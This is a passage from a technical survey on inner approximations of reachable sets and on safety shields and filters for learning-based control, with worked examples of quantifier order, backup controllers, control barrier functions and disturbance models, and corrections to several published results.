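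The 2020 version was much faster on its benchmarks. For a hovering quadrotor with ten coordinates and a horizon of half a second, it took 1.28 seconds with constant controls and 6.49 seconds with controls that change at every time step. On a standard chemical-reaction model, it took 1.26 seconds, compared with 89 seconds for an earlier method. But in its narrowest direction, the inner set was 27.7 per cent as wide as the outer set, compared with 55 per cent for the slower method. A polynomial example took 0.02 seconds, compared with more than 334 seconds for a Hamilton-Jacobi method that relies on semidefinite programs. Goubault and Putot caution that this last comparison is difficult because they had only pictures of the other method's results and used a slightly different target.

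### Which set the speed buys

Both papers approximate the forward robust set

{z : ∀d ∃u ∃x₀: z = ξ(t; x₀, u, d)}.

Its quantifiers are in the reverse of the classical order, and like other forward sets with ∀d, the set gives little information about what a controller can do from a given initial state. Reversing time gives a backward set in which the initial state is fixed, but the order is still ∀d∃u, so the guarantee holds only for a controller that knows the whole disturbance in advance.

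How much this matters depends on how quickly the control takes effect. The Dubins vehicle, a standard model of a car or aircraft in the plane, moves at constant speed and can only steer. A sideways push shifts its position at once, while steering shifts it only after the heading has changed. If the push comes late, a controller that can react only when it happens may not have time to correct for it, but one given the push in advance could have steered early.

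The guarantee also covers only the kinds of disturbance in the model, such as the constant pushes on the car in the opening example. In the 2019 example of a car's position controller, the result is robust to one gain that varies piecewise linearly with a slope between −2 and 2, but it may not hold if that gain jumps. In the 2020 paper, the disturbances are constant, or constant on each time step.

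One result of the 2020 paper cannot be right as printed. A Dubins vehicle moves at speed 5 and steers at a rate of up to 1. Disturbances add up to 1 to its velocity along each axis and up to 5 to its turning rate. After half a second it must be in a square of side 1. If the turning disturbance stays at +5 or at −5, the vehicle turns left or right respectively at a rate between 4 and 6, whatever the steering input, and ends up more than 1.6 to that side of its original heading. The final positions in the two cases are more than 3 apart, so the square cannot contain both, even if the steering is chosen with the disturbance known in advance. The exact ∀d∃u set is therefore empty, but the paper presents a nonempty robust inner approximation, smaller than the one without disturbances. Either the paper misprints a bound or the plotted set is not an inner approximation of the set it defines.

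### Exact arrival and its relaxations

When the control comes before the disturbance, a forward set demands exact arrival at a single point z, which is usually too strict, as noted at the start. Goubault and Putot's 2023 paper gives a formula that makes the difficulty precise. Let

z = c + g₁y₁ + … + g_N y_N, with every yᵢ in [−1, 1],

where each yᵢ has its own quantifier, in a given order. Add |gᵢ| for every ∃ and subtract |gᵢ| for every ∀. The set of z that satisfy the formula is the interval around c with this total as its half-width, provided that the running total, counted from any ∀ to the end of the formula, is not negative. Otherwise the set is empty.

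If the last quantifier is a ∀ and its variable has any influence, the total from there on is negative. In this linear case, ∃u∀d with an exact end point therefore always gives an empty set, however strong the control is. A non-empty set needs an ∃ after the disturbance, and the simplest choice is a tolerance r on the final state. In the line example, where the control can shift the state by 2 in total and the disturbance by 1, the order is then ∃u ∀d ∃r. The set is non-empty if r ≥ 1, and its half-width is 2 − 1 + r = r + 1, as in the table of the six sets. The formula also covers feedback. In the two-step example, where each input can shift the state by 1 per step, the order ∃u₀∀d₀∃u₁∀d₁∃r with r = 1.5 gives running totals of 0.5 from d₁ on and 0.5 from d₀ on, and a half-width of 1.5. With r = 0.5, the total from d₁ on is −0.5 and the set is empty.

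For nonlinear systems, the method puts bounds on each influence into this formula. Computation time grows slowly with the number of alternations. A random linear problem with 2,000 variables and 1,000 alternations of ∀ and ∃ took 28 seconds, and a vehicle problem with 50 control steps took 149 seconds. The inner and outer bounds are both exact for linear functions with a single output, but they can be loose for nonlinear functions. In one nonlinear example, the inner interval was a third as wide as the range estimated by sampling, and the outer interval was more than twice as wide as that range. For the vehicle problems, sampling was too slow or too coarse to assess how tight the bounds were.

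Another relaxation lets the arrival time vary. In the running example, a Dubins vehicle drives at speed 1 for up to half a second, and a disturbance adds up to 0.01 to its velocity along the x-axis. Its initial position along that axis can be anywhere in [−0.1, 0.1]. The question is which positions x it can be sure to pass, with the order ∃u ∃x₀ ∀d ∃t. The choice of x₀ contributes 0.1 on either side. The disturbance can shift the vehicle by up to 0.005. The time can add anything from 0 to at least 0.495, the distance at the lowest speed. These terms give the inner approximation reported earlier:

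[−0.1 + 0.005, 0.1 + 0.495 − 0.005] = [−0.095, 0.590].

The exact interval, [−0.1, 0.595], is slightly larger. At the upper end, the method counts the headwind twice, once in the lowest speed and once as a separate shift. At the lower end, it subtracts a shift for the wind although the wind has had no time to act. The initial positions, which the vehicle reaches at time 0 without moving, account for 0.2 of this interval's length.

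The time relaxation works for only one coordinate, because there is only one arrival time. When the vehicle's position and heading must all match, Goubault and Putot assign the time to x and allow small tolerances for the other two, about 0.00013 for y and 0.005 for the heading. They then prove that the joint set contains the box [−0.095, 0.590] × [−0.0925, 0.0925] × [−0.01, 0.01].

Both relaxations change the guarantee. With a time relaxation, the system passes through the point at a moment the controller cannot predict and may not stay there. With a tolerance, it arrives on time but only near the point. A tolerance usually suits a shield or a landing controller, because its target is a region.

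### Any order of quantifiers, with a target region

The 2026 method of Goubault and colleagues includes the region in the problem as a box G. It looks for the initial states x that satisfy a formula made of any sequence of ∀ and ∃ followed by "f lies in G". Since f lies in G exactly when it equals some z in G, the method adds ∃z ∈ G as the last quantifier and replaces the condition with f − z = 0. This ∃ serves as the tolerance, so ∃u∀d problems can have solutions without further relaxation.

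The algorithm divides the domain into boxes. For each box, it computes an inner approximation of the possible values of f − z, with ∀ over the states in the box as the first quantifier. If this interval contains 0, every state in the box is a solution. The algorithm also computes an outer approximation with ∃ over the states. If this second interval does not contain 0, no state in the box is a solution. When neither test succeeds, the algorithm cuts the box in two and repeats the tests on each half, until the pieces are smaller than a chosen size.

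The paper's main example has one variable x and one disturbance p in [0, 1/4]:

∀p: p² − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) lies in [−1/4, 1/4].

The solutions form three separate intervals, around 1, 2 and 3, and a method that works outwards from a single point finds at most one of them. For the box [17/18, 19/18], the inner approximation of f − z is about [−0.042, 0.073], which contains 0, so the algorithm accepts the box. If the program never splits the domain of p, about 6 per cent of the search region remains undecided however small the boxes are. The midpoint method described earlier reduces the undecided part to almost nothing, and takes 31 seconds at the finest resolution.

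If the solution set has no volume, like a curve in the plane, no box fits inside it, so this approach gives an empty inner approximation.

The paper also works through a backward problem by hand, but the solution contains a mistake. The Dubins vehicle from the running example has to reach a position between 0.49 and 1 along the x-axis within half a second, and the unknown is its initial position x₀ in [−0.1, 0.1]. The quantifiers are ∃ for the steering and the other initial coordinates, then ∀ for the disturbance, then ∃ for the time. The paper concludes that the solution set contains [0.05, 0.1] and no point of [−0.1, 0].

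But a vehicle that starts at 0 and drives straight ahead covers at least 0.495 against the worst disturbance, so it gets past 0.49. In fact every start from −0.005 upwards succeeds. The error is in the arithmetic for the outer approximation, which adds the target interval [0.49, 1] instead of subtracting it and also reverses the contribution of the arrival time. With the signs corrected, the terms for the box [−0.1, 0] are

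- between −0.1 and 0 for the initial position,
- nothing for the disturbance, whose least influence is 0,
- between 0 and 0.505 for the time,
- between −1 and −0.49 for the target.

The sum is [−1.1, 0.015], which contains 0, so the test does not exclude the box. The corrected tests accept every x₀ ≥ 0 (apart from a rounding error below 10⁻⁷) and reject every x₀ below about −0.015. The exact threshold, −0.005, lies between these two values.

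The error does not affect the lemmas behind the tests. Because the region here is a goal, wrongly excluding states only discards usable ones. If a region were unsafe and the formula described the states from which the control cannot avoid it, the same error would classify some of those states as safe.

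## Inner approximations inside a shield

A shield uses a computed safe set while the system runs. At each step it measures the state, receives the agent's proposed action, and either passes the action on or replaces it. Control engineers call a shield a safety filter. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), any control algorithm may propose the next input for a racing car, and the filter decides in real time whether the car receives it unchanged. Since the agent may propose anything, the safety guarantee has to come from the safe set and the shield's check.

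### The check at each step

Let K be the set of states that satisfy the safety constraint, and let S be the computed safe set, which lies inside K. In state x, the shield accepts an action u if

f(x, u, d) ∈ S for every d ∈ D.

Otherwise it looks for another action that passes the same test. Such an action exists in every state of S exactly when

∀x ∈ S ∃u ∈ U ∀d ∈ D: f(x, u, d) ∈ S.

If the system is in S, an accepted action keeps it there for one step, whatever the disturbance. By induction, a system that starts in S stays in S, and therefore in K, as long as the model and the bounds on d are correct.

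The condition is robust invariance with the control acting first in each step, as in the leadership kernel, because a shield has to release u before d takes effect. A set computed for ∀d∃u need not satisfy this condition.

For a linear system xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + Edₖ, the shield tests whether Ax + Bu lies in S ⊖ ED, where ED is again the set of shifts that the disturbance can cause in one step. If the shield can only approximate S ⊖ ED, it needs an inner approximation, because an outer one could accept unsafe actions. Replacing a proposed action with the nearest acceptable one is called action projection. If S is a polytope, finding that action is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly.

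### A safe set for a controller that sees the disturbance

Take the drone in its corridor again, now with one decision per second:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ + dₖ, with |uₖ| ≤ 1, |dₖ| ≤ 0.5 and the constraint |x| ≤ 0.4.

A controller that sees dₖ before it acts can choose uₖ = −dₖ and keep the state where it is, so the whole interval is invariant for this controller. A shield acts without seeing dₖ, so the disturbance spreads the next state over a width of 1. No set inside the corridor is wider than 0.8, so no non-empty invariant set exists for a shield.

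Suppose an engineer uses S = [−0.4, 0.4] in the shield anyway. If the shield tests every disturbance, it rejects every action in every state, so the mistake is obvious at the first step. If it predicts the next state without the disturbance, it accepts every action with |x + u| ≤ 0.4, and the engineer may not notice the mistake until a disturbance occurs.

The best available action is then u = −x, which makes the next state equal to d. If d is uniformly distributed over [−0.5, 0.5], the drone leaves the corridor with probability 0.2 per step and survives 20 steps with probability 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012. An agent that always steers to the upper edge, 0.4, leaves with probability 0.5 per step. Against a worst-case disturbance, every run ends at the first step.

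With the constraint |x| ≤ 0.6, both orders give the whole interval. The shield has to choose u so that |x + u| ≤ 0.1. It can do this from every state in the corridor, and the disturbance then moves the drone at most to the edge.

Even here the acceptable actions differ. If a push of 0.5 is known in advance, the controller may use any u with x + u between −1.1 and 0.1. A shield that took this larger range from a program written for advance knowledge of the push would accept u = −0.6 at x = 0. Any push to the left would then take the drone out of the corridor, even though the safe set was correct.

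### A cooperative disturbance

An unstable system shows the effect of the opposite assumption, that the disturbance helps. Let

xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ + dₖ, with |uₖ| ≤ 1, |dₖ| ≤ 0.1 and the constraint |x| ≤ 5.

From x = 0.9, full control u = −1 gives 0.8, and the disturbance adds at most 0.1, so the state can stay in [−0.9, 0.9]. Beyond 0.9, the excess over 0.9 doubles at every step under the worst disturbance, even with full control. From 1.0 the state goes to 1.1, 1.3, 1.7, 2.5, 4.1 and 7.3, which breaks the constraint at the sixth step. The largest robustly invariant set is therefore [−0.9, 0.9], much smaller than the constraint set.

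A program that merges the two inputs into one with a bound of 1.1 returns [−1.1, 1.1]. Suppose a shield uses this set and tests every disturbance correctly. At x = 0.5 it accepts u = 0, because the next state is at most 1.1. If the disturbance is 0.1, the system reaches 1.1, where no action passes the test. Full control takes the state to 1.2 before the next disturbance, and any disturbance except −0.1 leaves it above 1.1. From there the state moves away from zero even with full control and the most helpful disturbance. A shield with the correct set would have required u ≤ −0.2 at x = 0.5.

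Random testing may rarely visit the band between 0.9 and 1.1, but a learning agent can visit it often. If the agent's reward, such as speed or profit, increases towards the edge of the permitted region, the agent will learn to work there.

### Another sampling period

The corridor of half-width 0.4 fails because the shield acts only once per second. If it acts every h seconds and the wind speed is at most 0.5 metres per second, the wind can move the drone up to 0.5h metres between decisions. The whole corridor is invariant for h ≤ 0.8. If the engineer computes S for h = 0.5 but a slower computer runs the shield once per second, no action is safe.

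Computation time has a similar effect. If the shield takes one second to compute an action, that action is based on a measurement that is one second old, and two unknown disturbances act between the measurement and the resulting state. Together they spread the state over a width of 2, so even the corridor of half-width 0.6 has no safe set.

Sometimes the set survives a change of period but the check does not. The unstable system above is what one gets by sampling x′ = 0.69(x + u + d) once per second, where 0.69 stands for the natural logarithm of 2. Sampled every two seconds, it becomes

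xₖ₊₁ = 4xₖ + 3uₖ + 3dₖ.

The largest robustly invariant set is [−0.9, 0.9] for both periods. At x = 0.5, a shield built for one second accepts u = −0.2. If the system holds this action for two seconds, the state ends up between 1.1 and 1.7, outside the set.

A set can also pass the check at every sampling instant while the system breaks the constraint in between. Suppose the state turns around the origin by a quarter turn per step. The square with corners at (±1, ±1) maps onto itself, so it looks invariant. But half a step after leaving (1, 1), the state is on one of the axes, 1.41 from the origin and outside the square. Kaynama and colleagues avoid this with the margin described earlier, the greatest speed times the longest interval. They also note that a set their continuous-time recursion no longer changes need not be invariant, as it would be in discrete time, because trajectories may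 leave it between the division points and come back. The invariant set is then a larger one, which also includes the states that the system passes through on the way back.

### Safe states that do not form an invariant set

Every state in [0.85, 0.9] is safe for the unstable system, so this interval is a valid inner approximation of the safe set. But it is useless as the set S of a shield. The disturbance spreads the next state over a width of 0.2 and the interval is only 0.05 wide, so no action passes the shield's test. The control that keeps the system safe from 0.87 takes it through states outside the interval.

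In one dimension, widening the interval solves the problem, since any interval inside [−0.9, 0.9] that is at least 0.2 wide is invariant for this system. In [0.7, 0.9], for instance, the action u = 0.8 − 2x keeps every state in the interval. No such simple rule exists in several dimensions, where replacing an invariant polytope or ellipsoid with a smaller, simpler one can destroy the invariance even though the smaller set contains only safe states. A program therefore has to check invariance for the final set, after all simplifications.

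Invariance also fails when a program computes safety over a finite horizon. Let Xₖ contain the states from which the control can satisfy |x| ≤ 5 for k more steps against every disturbance. Its half-width is 5 for k = 0, and each further step halves the gap between the half-width and 0.9. The table compares these sets with Tₖ, the set of states from which the control can bring the system into [−0.1, 0.1] in k steps. The action u = −2x then keeps the state in that interval forever, since it makes the next state equal to d.

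| Steps k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width of Xₖ (safe for k steps) | 5 | 2.95 | 1.93 | 1.41 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Half-width of Tₖ (reaches the small interval) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.875 |

None of the sets Xₖ is invariant. If the program stops after five steps and the shield uses [−1.03, 1.03] as a permanent safe set, it has no acceptable action at the edge, because the worst next state is 1.16. Every Xₖ contains the invariant set, so stopping early gives an outer approximation of the states that are safe for all time, even if the program computes each step exactly.

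The sets Tₖ approach 0.9 from below. Each is invariant because the control can steer from Tₖ into Tₖ₋₁, which lies inside Tₖ, so the program may stop after any number of steps. Growing a safe set outwards from a small invariant one is therefore a standard way to get a set that a shield can use. The quadrotor target of Wetzlinger and Althoff, described earlier, is one such starting set.

In practice each Tₖ is an inner approximation, and because of approximation error it may no longer contain Tₖ₋₁. The shield can then follow the sets in order of their index. From a state in T₄ it accepts only actions that lead into T₃ for every disturbance, from T₃ only actions that lead into T₂ for every disturbance, and so on down to T₀, where the system can remain.

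A shield can also use the sets Xₖ if it tracks the index k, but its guarantee then lasts only a finite number of steps. With five steps left, the shield requires the next state to lie in X₄, then in X₃, and so on until the guarantee ends after the fifth step. The controller of Kaynama and colleagues extends this time, as in their quadrotor example, because it moves to the next set only when it has to. While the state is inside the current set, the agent may choose any input, even one from a learning algorithm.

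### Backup controllers

Instead of storing a set S, a shield can also check while the system runs whether it can still be brought to safety. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three such methods. All three need a backup policy and a terminal set in which that policy can keep the system forever. For a car, the backup policy might be to brake, and the terminal set would contain the states in which the car stands still. A state is recoverable if the backup policy brings the system from there into the terminal set within a fixed time, without breaking the constraint on the way.

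The simplest of the three methods, model predictive shielding, accepts the agent's action if it leads to a recoverable state. Otherwise it applies the backup policy, which is sure to work because the shield checked one step earlier that the current state was recoverable. The recoverable states serve as S, but the shield tests only the states that the system is about to enter. This helps in systems with many coordinates, where nobody can compute S in advance.

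The designer replaces ∃u with one fixed policy and keeps the ∀ over the disturbance. If the shield tests the backup policy against every disturbance, the recoverable states form an inner approximation of the safe set. In the unstable example, let the backup policy be u = −2x, clipped to [−1, 1], and let the terminal set be [−0.1, 0.1]. The states recoverable within four steps are those with |x| ≤ 0.85, the same as T₄.

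If the shield simulates the backup policy without a disturbance, it accepts every state up to 0.94, because the simulated states from 0.94 are 0.88, 0.76, 0.52 and 0.04. Under the worst disturbance, the real system goes from 0.94 to 0.98, 1.06 and 1.22, and it breaks the constraint at the seventh step even though the backup policy applies full control throughout.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), which proposed the method, assumes known and deterministic dynamics. Kim and colleagues state all three methods for systems without a disturbance. The proofs are correct under these assumptions but do not cover the example above.

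The other two methods differ in how much freedom the agent gets. Backup CBF (control barrier function) applies the input closest to the agent's that still allows a rescue. Gatekeeper looks for the longest time the system can follow the agent and still be rescued afterwards. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the agent's input unchanged wherever model predictive shielding does, and sometimes elsewhere. Between updates, gatekeeper counts down the approved time without checking again, so a disturbance such as wind can carry the system off the approved path. A robust version would have to test every disturbance over the whole approved stretch, or check again at every step.

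All three are conservative because they check whether the backup policy can save the system, not whether the agent's own course is safe. A car that brakes whenever safety is in doubt makes little progress. Banerjee and Biswas (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let a planner choose the safe recovery action that best serves the task. They prove that the resulting loss of reward shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead. The method still needs a terminal region. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes this family of shields as limited by the need for a representation of the safe states on which to plan.

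*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) adds a random disturbance with a known distribution. To check a state, the shield plans a path to an equilibrium point, ignoring the disturbance. It then simulates the backup controller many times with random disturbances and fits a box B(t) around the deviations from the path at each time t. The state passes if the planned path stays in K ⊖ B(t) and ends in the terminal set minus the last box.

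The Minkowski difference puts the disturbance after the control, as a shield requires. But the boxes contain only the disturbances that occurred in the simulations. A long run of pushes in one direction is possible but rarely appears in a sample, so the boxes are too small for the worst case. Li and Bastani therefore claim only that, with high probability, a recoverable state is followed by another recoverable state, and they note that this gives no guarantee for all time. To make the method fast enough, they also precompute the boxes from a single initial state and find the terminal set by sampling, shortcuts they acknowledge break the theoretical guarantee.

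### How published shields order the choices

The shield that gave the idea its name, by Alshiekh and colleagues, uses a finite model of the environment. It either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or corrects the agent's choice afterwards. A program finds the safe actions by solving a game between the system and the environment. The environment moves first in each round, so the quantifier order looks like ∀d∃u.

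However, the environment's move is the observation of the current state, which reflects only past disturbances. The next disturbance affects the next observation, and the shield allows an action only if it leads to a winning state "no matter what the next observation is". The order is therefore ∃u∀d. If the observations also included the coming disturbance, the same program would compute the set for ∀d∃u.

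Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 flow out whether the valve is open or closed. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the level can rise by 6 litres in three seconds. With average flows it would rise by 3, so a shield based on averages could allow opening at 96, from which the level could reach 102. In the best case, with 1 litre per second flowing each way, the level would not rise and the shield would never need to block the valve.

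If the observed levels contradict the model, for instance because a fault lets water in faster than 2 litres per second, the system counts as having won the game. In the water-tank example, the program merges all such cases into one winning state, and from then on the shield blocks nothing. This makes sense for the proof, which covers only environments that fit the model, but in a real tank one disturbance outside D can switch the protection off.

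Later shields for finite models keep the same quantifier order. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) calls a state safe if some strategy of the controller keeps the system in safe states against every strategy of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty in its grid worlds. In one, the floor next to a lava field is slippery, and the paper's program minimises the probability that the agent ever slides into the lava. In the other, an opponent chases the agent, and the program solves a game against a worst-case opponent. In both cases the program automatically generates the model from the environment and computes the shield once, before training begins.

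Filters for continuous systems usually rely on Hamilton-Jacobi methods. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a filter by Hsu and colleagues that accepts the task policy's action only if another policy could afterwards keep the system safe against every disturbance for H steps. A forward reachability computation verifies this. The check has the right quantifier order, but it guarantees safety for only H steps, as the sets Xₖ do. In the unstable example with H = 5, the criterion would accept a next state of 1.02, from which the worst disturbance eventually breaks the constraint.

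Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, aim at safety for all time. Let g(x) be a margin that is negative exactly in the forbidden states. Their value function satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) },

and the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest robustly invariant set. The maximum over u stands outside the minimum over d, so the disturbance can respond to the control at every step. They call this its "informational advantage".

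The value function leads to two kinds of filter. The first leaves the agent's action alone if the worst next state still has V ≥ 0, and otherwise switches to a fallback action that keeps the worst-case value as high as possible. The second applies the action closest to the agent's that prevents the value from falling too fast. A function that supports such a condition is called a control barrier function, and the condition is

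min_d V(f(x, u, d)) ≥ β(V(x)),

where β might, for example, return half of its argument.

The unstable example shows the difference, with the simpler margin 0.9 − |x| in place of V. At x = 0.5 the agent proposes u = 0, which could take the state to 1.1, so both filters intervene. The switching filter applies u = −1, which brings the state close to zero. The barrier filter must keep at least half of the current margin of 0.4. The next state can therefore be at most 0.7, so the filter applies u = −0.4. A plain projection, which requires only that the next state lie in [−0.9, 0.9], would apply u = −0.2.

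Oh and colleagues prove that, from any state with V ≥ 0, every action that satisfies the barrier condition leads to a state in which another such action exists. This is the invariance condition again, and it holds only for the exact value function. For systems with many coordinates, they train neural networks to approximate the value function. Another network, which takes the state and the proposed action as input, supplies the disturbance, because minimising over all disturbances in real time would take too long.

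This second network changes the quantifier, because the filter considers one disturbance instead of every disturbance. If the network misses a more harmful disturbance, the filter accepts actions that it should reject. Oh and colleagues prove robustness only against disturbance policies close to the learned one, assuming that the learned one is the worst in its neighbourhood. They suggest further verification after training, by statistical calibration or simulating ahead.

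| Shield or filter | Disturbance in the check | Order within a step | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | everything the finite model allows | ∃u∀d | all time, if the model covers the environment |
| Kaynama and colleagues | every signal within the bounds | disturbance responds to control | a linear model, for a fixed horizon or longer |
| Kim and colleagues, all three methods | none | only ∃u | systems without a disturbance |
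| Li and Bastani | random samples | u, then random d | recoverability of the next state, with high probability |
| Hsu and colleagues | every value within the bounds | ∃u∀d | H steps |
| Oh and colleagues, exact | every value within the bounds | ∃u∀d | all time |
| Oh and colleagues, neural | the answer of one trained network | u, then that answer | disturbance policies near the trained one |

Other recent shields deliberately give up worst-case guarantees. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) starts from a given linear backup policy and its invariant set, and uses a learned model to judge recoverability. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses a statistical bound on prediction errors as its margin for the disturbance.

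### What safe test runs prove

Most of these works also report experiments, and some of the results look like proofs of safety. Li and Bastani tested their shield on a pole balanced on a cart and on two kinds of particle that steer around obstacles. Without a shield, the agent was often unsafe, and a shield that ignored the disturbance helped only slightly. With the robust shield, the measured probability of safety was 1.0 in all three environments, but in the hardest one the probability of reaching the goal dropped by about 20 per cent.

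Each experiment had 50 scenarios and three random seeds. If these made 150 independent runs, a shield that fails in 1 per cent of runs would still have more than a one in five chance of showing no failures. The disturbances were also random and small, at most 0.01 per step in each velocity, so the experiments give little evidence of how the shield would handle an unlucky sequence of pushes in one direction.

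Oh and colleagues test safety filters against a worst-case disturbance. Their first system is a pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of upright while a bounded force disturbs it. For each of three filters, they computed the most harmful disturbance on a grid and started 20 runs near the edge of the filter's safe set. All the runs were safe, so the test did not separate the valid filters from one whose barrier function they describe as invalid for this pendulum because its design ignores the limit on the motor. The safe sets did differ in size. The neural network nearly recovered the largest robustly invariant set, which they had computed separately, and the two hand-made barrier functions covered much less of it.

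The second system is a simulated four-legged robot with 36 coordinates, too many for any grid. The opponent may push its body at any point and in any direction with up to 50 newtons, and a run fails if a corner of the body comes within 10 centimetres of the ground. Over 50 runs, the robot stayed safe in 16 per cent without a filter, 38 per cent with the switching filter and 100 per cent with the barrier filter. With exact value functions, the two filters would protect the same states. Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the neural networks. The switching filter intervenes only at the last moment, when a small error in the value is enough to make the robot fall, and it then switches back and forth so often that the robot hardly moves forward.

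The opponent in these runs was the same trained network that the barrier filter uses to predict the disturbance, so the filter could accurately predict the opponent's response to each action it considered. The runs fairly test whether the filter works as designed, but they do not show how the robot would fare against a push that the network never learned to make.

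## When the disturbance is not a worst-case adversary

Wind, friction and modelling error are not directed at causing failure, and most drivers and pedestrians are not trying to cause a collision. A shield that tests every disturbance still guards against an opponent like the one trained to make the four-legged robot fall. The objection is that it rules out many states and actions that are almost always harmless. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) points out that a bound on the disturbance at each moment lets an adversary push at full strength forever, while many real disturbances are strong but brief. *From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) objects to using the same bound everywhere. A drone in a city meets strong wind only in parts of some streets, but a filter with a single bound assumes strong wind everywhere.

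### Size, order and numerical error

A shield can be too cautious because D is too large, because the controller knows little when it acts, or because the computation is inexact. The objection concerns only the size of D. The table shows the difference for the line example x′ = u + d, with |u| ≤ 1, a target of half-width 0.4 and a time horizon of two seconds. It lists the half-width of the set of states from which the control can reach the target against every disturbance within the bound.

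| Bound on the disturbance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disturbance known in advance | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| three control stages | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | empty |
| one control stage | 2.4 | empty | empty | empty |

The size of D changes along each row, and the order of choices changes down each column. With a bound of 0.7, the disturbance can move the state by 0.47 during one of the three stages, more than the target's half-width. A fourth stage would bring the set back to 1.0.

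Numerical error is separate from both. With a bound of 0.5 and three stages, the disturbance's shift per stage is 1/3. A program that overestimates this shift as 0.4 returns a half-width of 1.2 instead of 1.4.

Measuring more often reduces the loss caused by the quantifier order, and more computation reduces the numerical error. If the disturbance set D is too large, only better knowledge of the disturbance helps.

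### Bounds learned from data

An early way to get that knowledge is to learn D while the system runs. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, treat the disturbance as a fixed but unknown function d(x) of the state. They estimate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function from measurements and becomes less certain away from them. They then solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, taking D at each state to be the interval that contains d(x) with 95 per cent probability. The disturbance in this equation still responds to the control, but within a smaller set.

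The 95 per cent applies to each state separately. If the errors at ten states were independent, the probability that all ten intervals are right would be only about 0.6. But Fisac and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if the intervals are right on just one level set of the value function between the current state and the edge of the safe set. The system has to cross that surface to leave the safe set, and the safe control can stop it there. They could compute the joint probability for only about 25 points at a time, so in their flights they checked only the current state, which gives a weaker, local guarantee.

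In one flight, a quadrotor began with a disturbance bound of ±1.5 metres per second squared everywhere. After ten seconds it computed a new safe set from its own data, but this set was too large. The measured disturbances soon approached the edge of the learned intervals, and the safety controller kept the vehicle away from the ground until an estimate from 20 seconds of data gave a smaller set.

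Tonkens and colleagues let the bound depend on the wind at the current position. They assume known limits on the wind's strength and on how much it can change per metre. Multiplying the second limit by the highest possible speed gives the fastest change per second. In the line example, suppose the wind is at most 0.1 at the start, changes by at most 0.1 per metre, and never exceeds 0.5. The drone's ground speed is at most 1.5, so the bound grows by at most 0.15 per second and reaches 0.4 at the end. With three stages, the half-width is 1.9, compared with 1.4 for a constant bound of 0.5.

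A filter that always assumes the fastest possible growth is safe for every such wind field. Tonkens and colleagues recommend a filter that uses recently measured growth instead, which is less restrictive but lacks this safety proof. They also define the value function with the order ∀d∃u over whole signals, but the equation they solve has max_u min_d, the right order for a filter.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) applies the idea to world models, neural networks that predict how a scene will develop. The disturbance changes the network's prediction, within a set calibrated from data.

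So and colleagues limit the disturbance's total effort instead of its size at each moment. For each state they define the least effort a disturbance needs to cause a failure under a fixed fallback policy. The policy is chosen before the disturbance, so the order is still ∃∀. In the line example, if the integral of |d| over the two seconds is at most 0.3, the half-width is 2.1, even without measurements. This budget allows a gust of 3 metres per second lasting a tenth of a second, but not a steady breeze of 0.2 metres per second, whose effort adds up to 0.4 over the two seconds.

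Their filter switches to the fallback policy when the least effort falls to a threshold. They prove that the system stays safe if the total effort always remains below the threshold. The proof needs this only for the effort since the last switch, so a weak wind that blows for hours does no harm if the fallback policy can recover from it. The proof assumes exact values, but in practice they train neural networks to estimate them, and they note that the guarantee does not automatically carry over.

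### A probability instead of "for every"

If the disturbance d is unbounded, as when it is normally distributed, many systems have no state that is safe for every d. The usual remedy is to require safety only with a certain probability. This requirement is weaker, but it still doesn't specify whether the controller or the disturbance acts first.

Take the earlier drone in the corridor |x| ≤ 0.4, with one decision per second, |u| ≤ 1, and d uniformly distributed over [−0.5, 0.5]. Suppose it has to be in the corridor after the next step with a probability of at least 0.9. If it chooses u before d occurs, its best chance is the one found earlier,

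max_u P(|x + u + d| ≤ 0.4) = 0.8,

so no state meets the requirement. If it sees d first, the relevant number is

P(there is a u with |x + u + d| ≤ 0.4) = 1,

and every state in the corridor meets it. As with the sets, the first number can never exceed the second. A program that estimates the probability by sampling d and then looks for a suitable u for each sample computes the second number, which is the wrong one for a shield.

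Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, use the order a shield needs. In every safe state there must be a control for which the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, and the noise becomes known only afterwards. To keep the probability of leaving the safe set within N steps below ε, it is enough that

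δ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/N).

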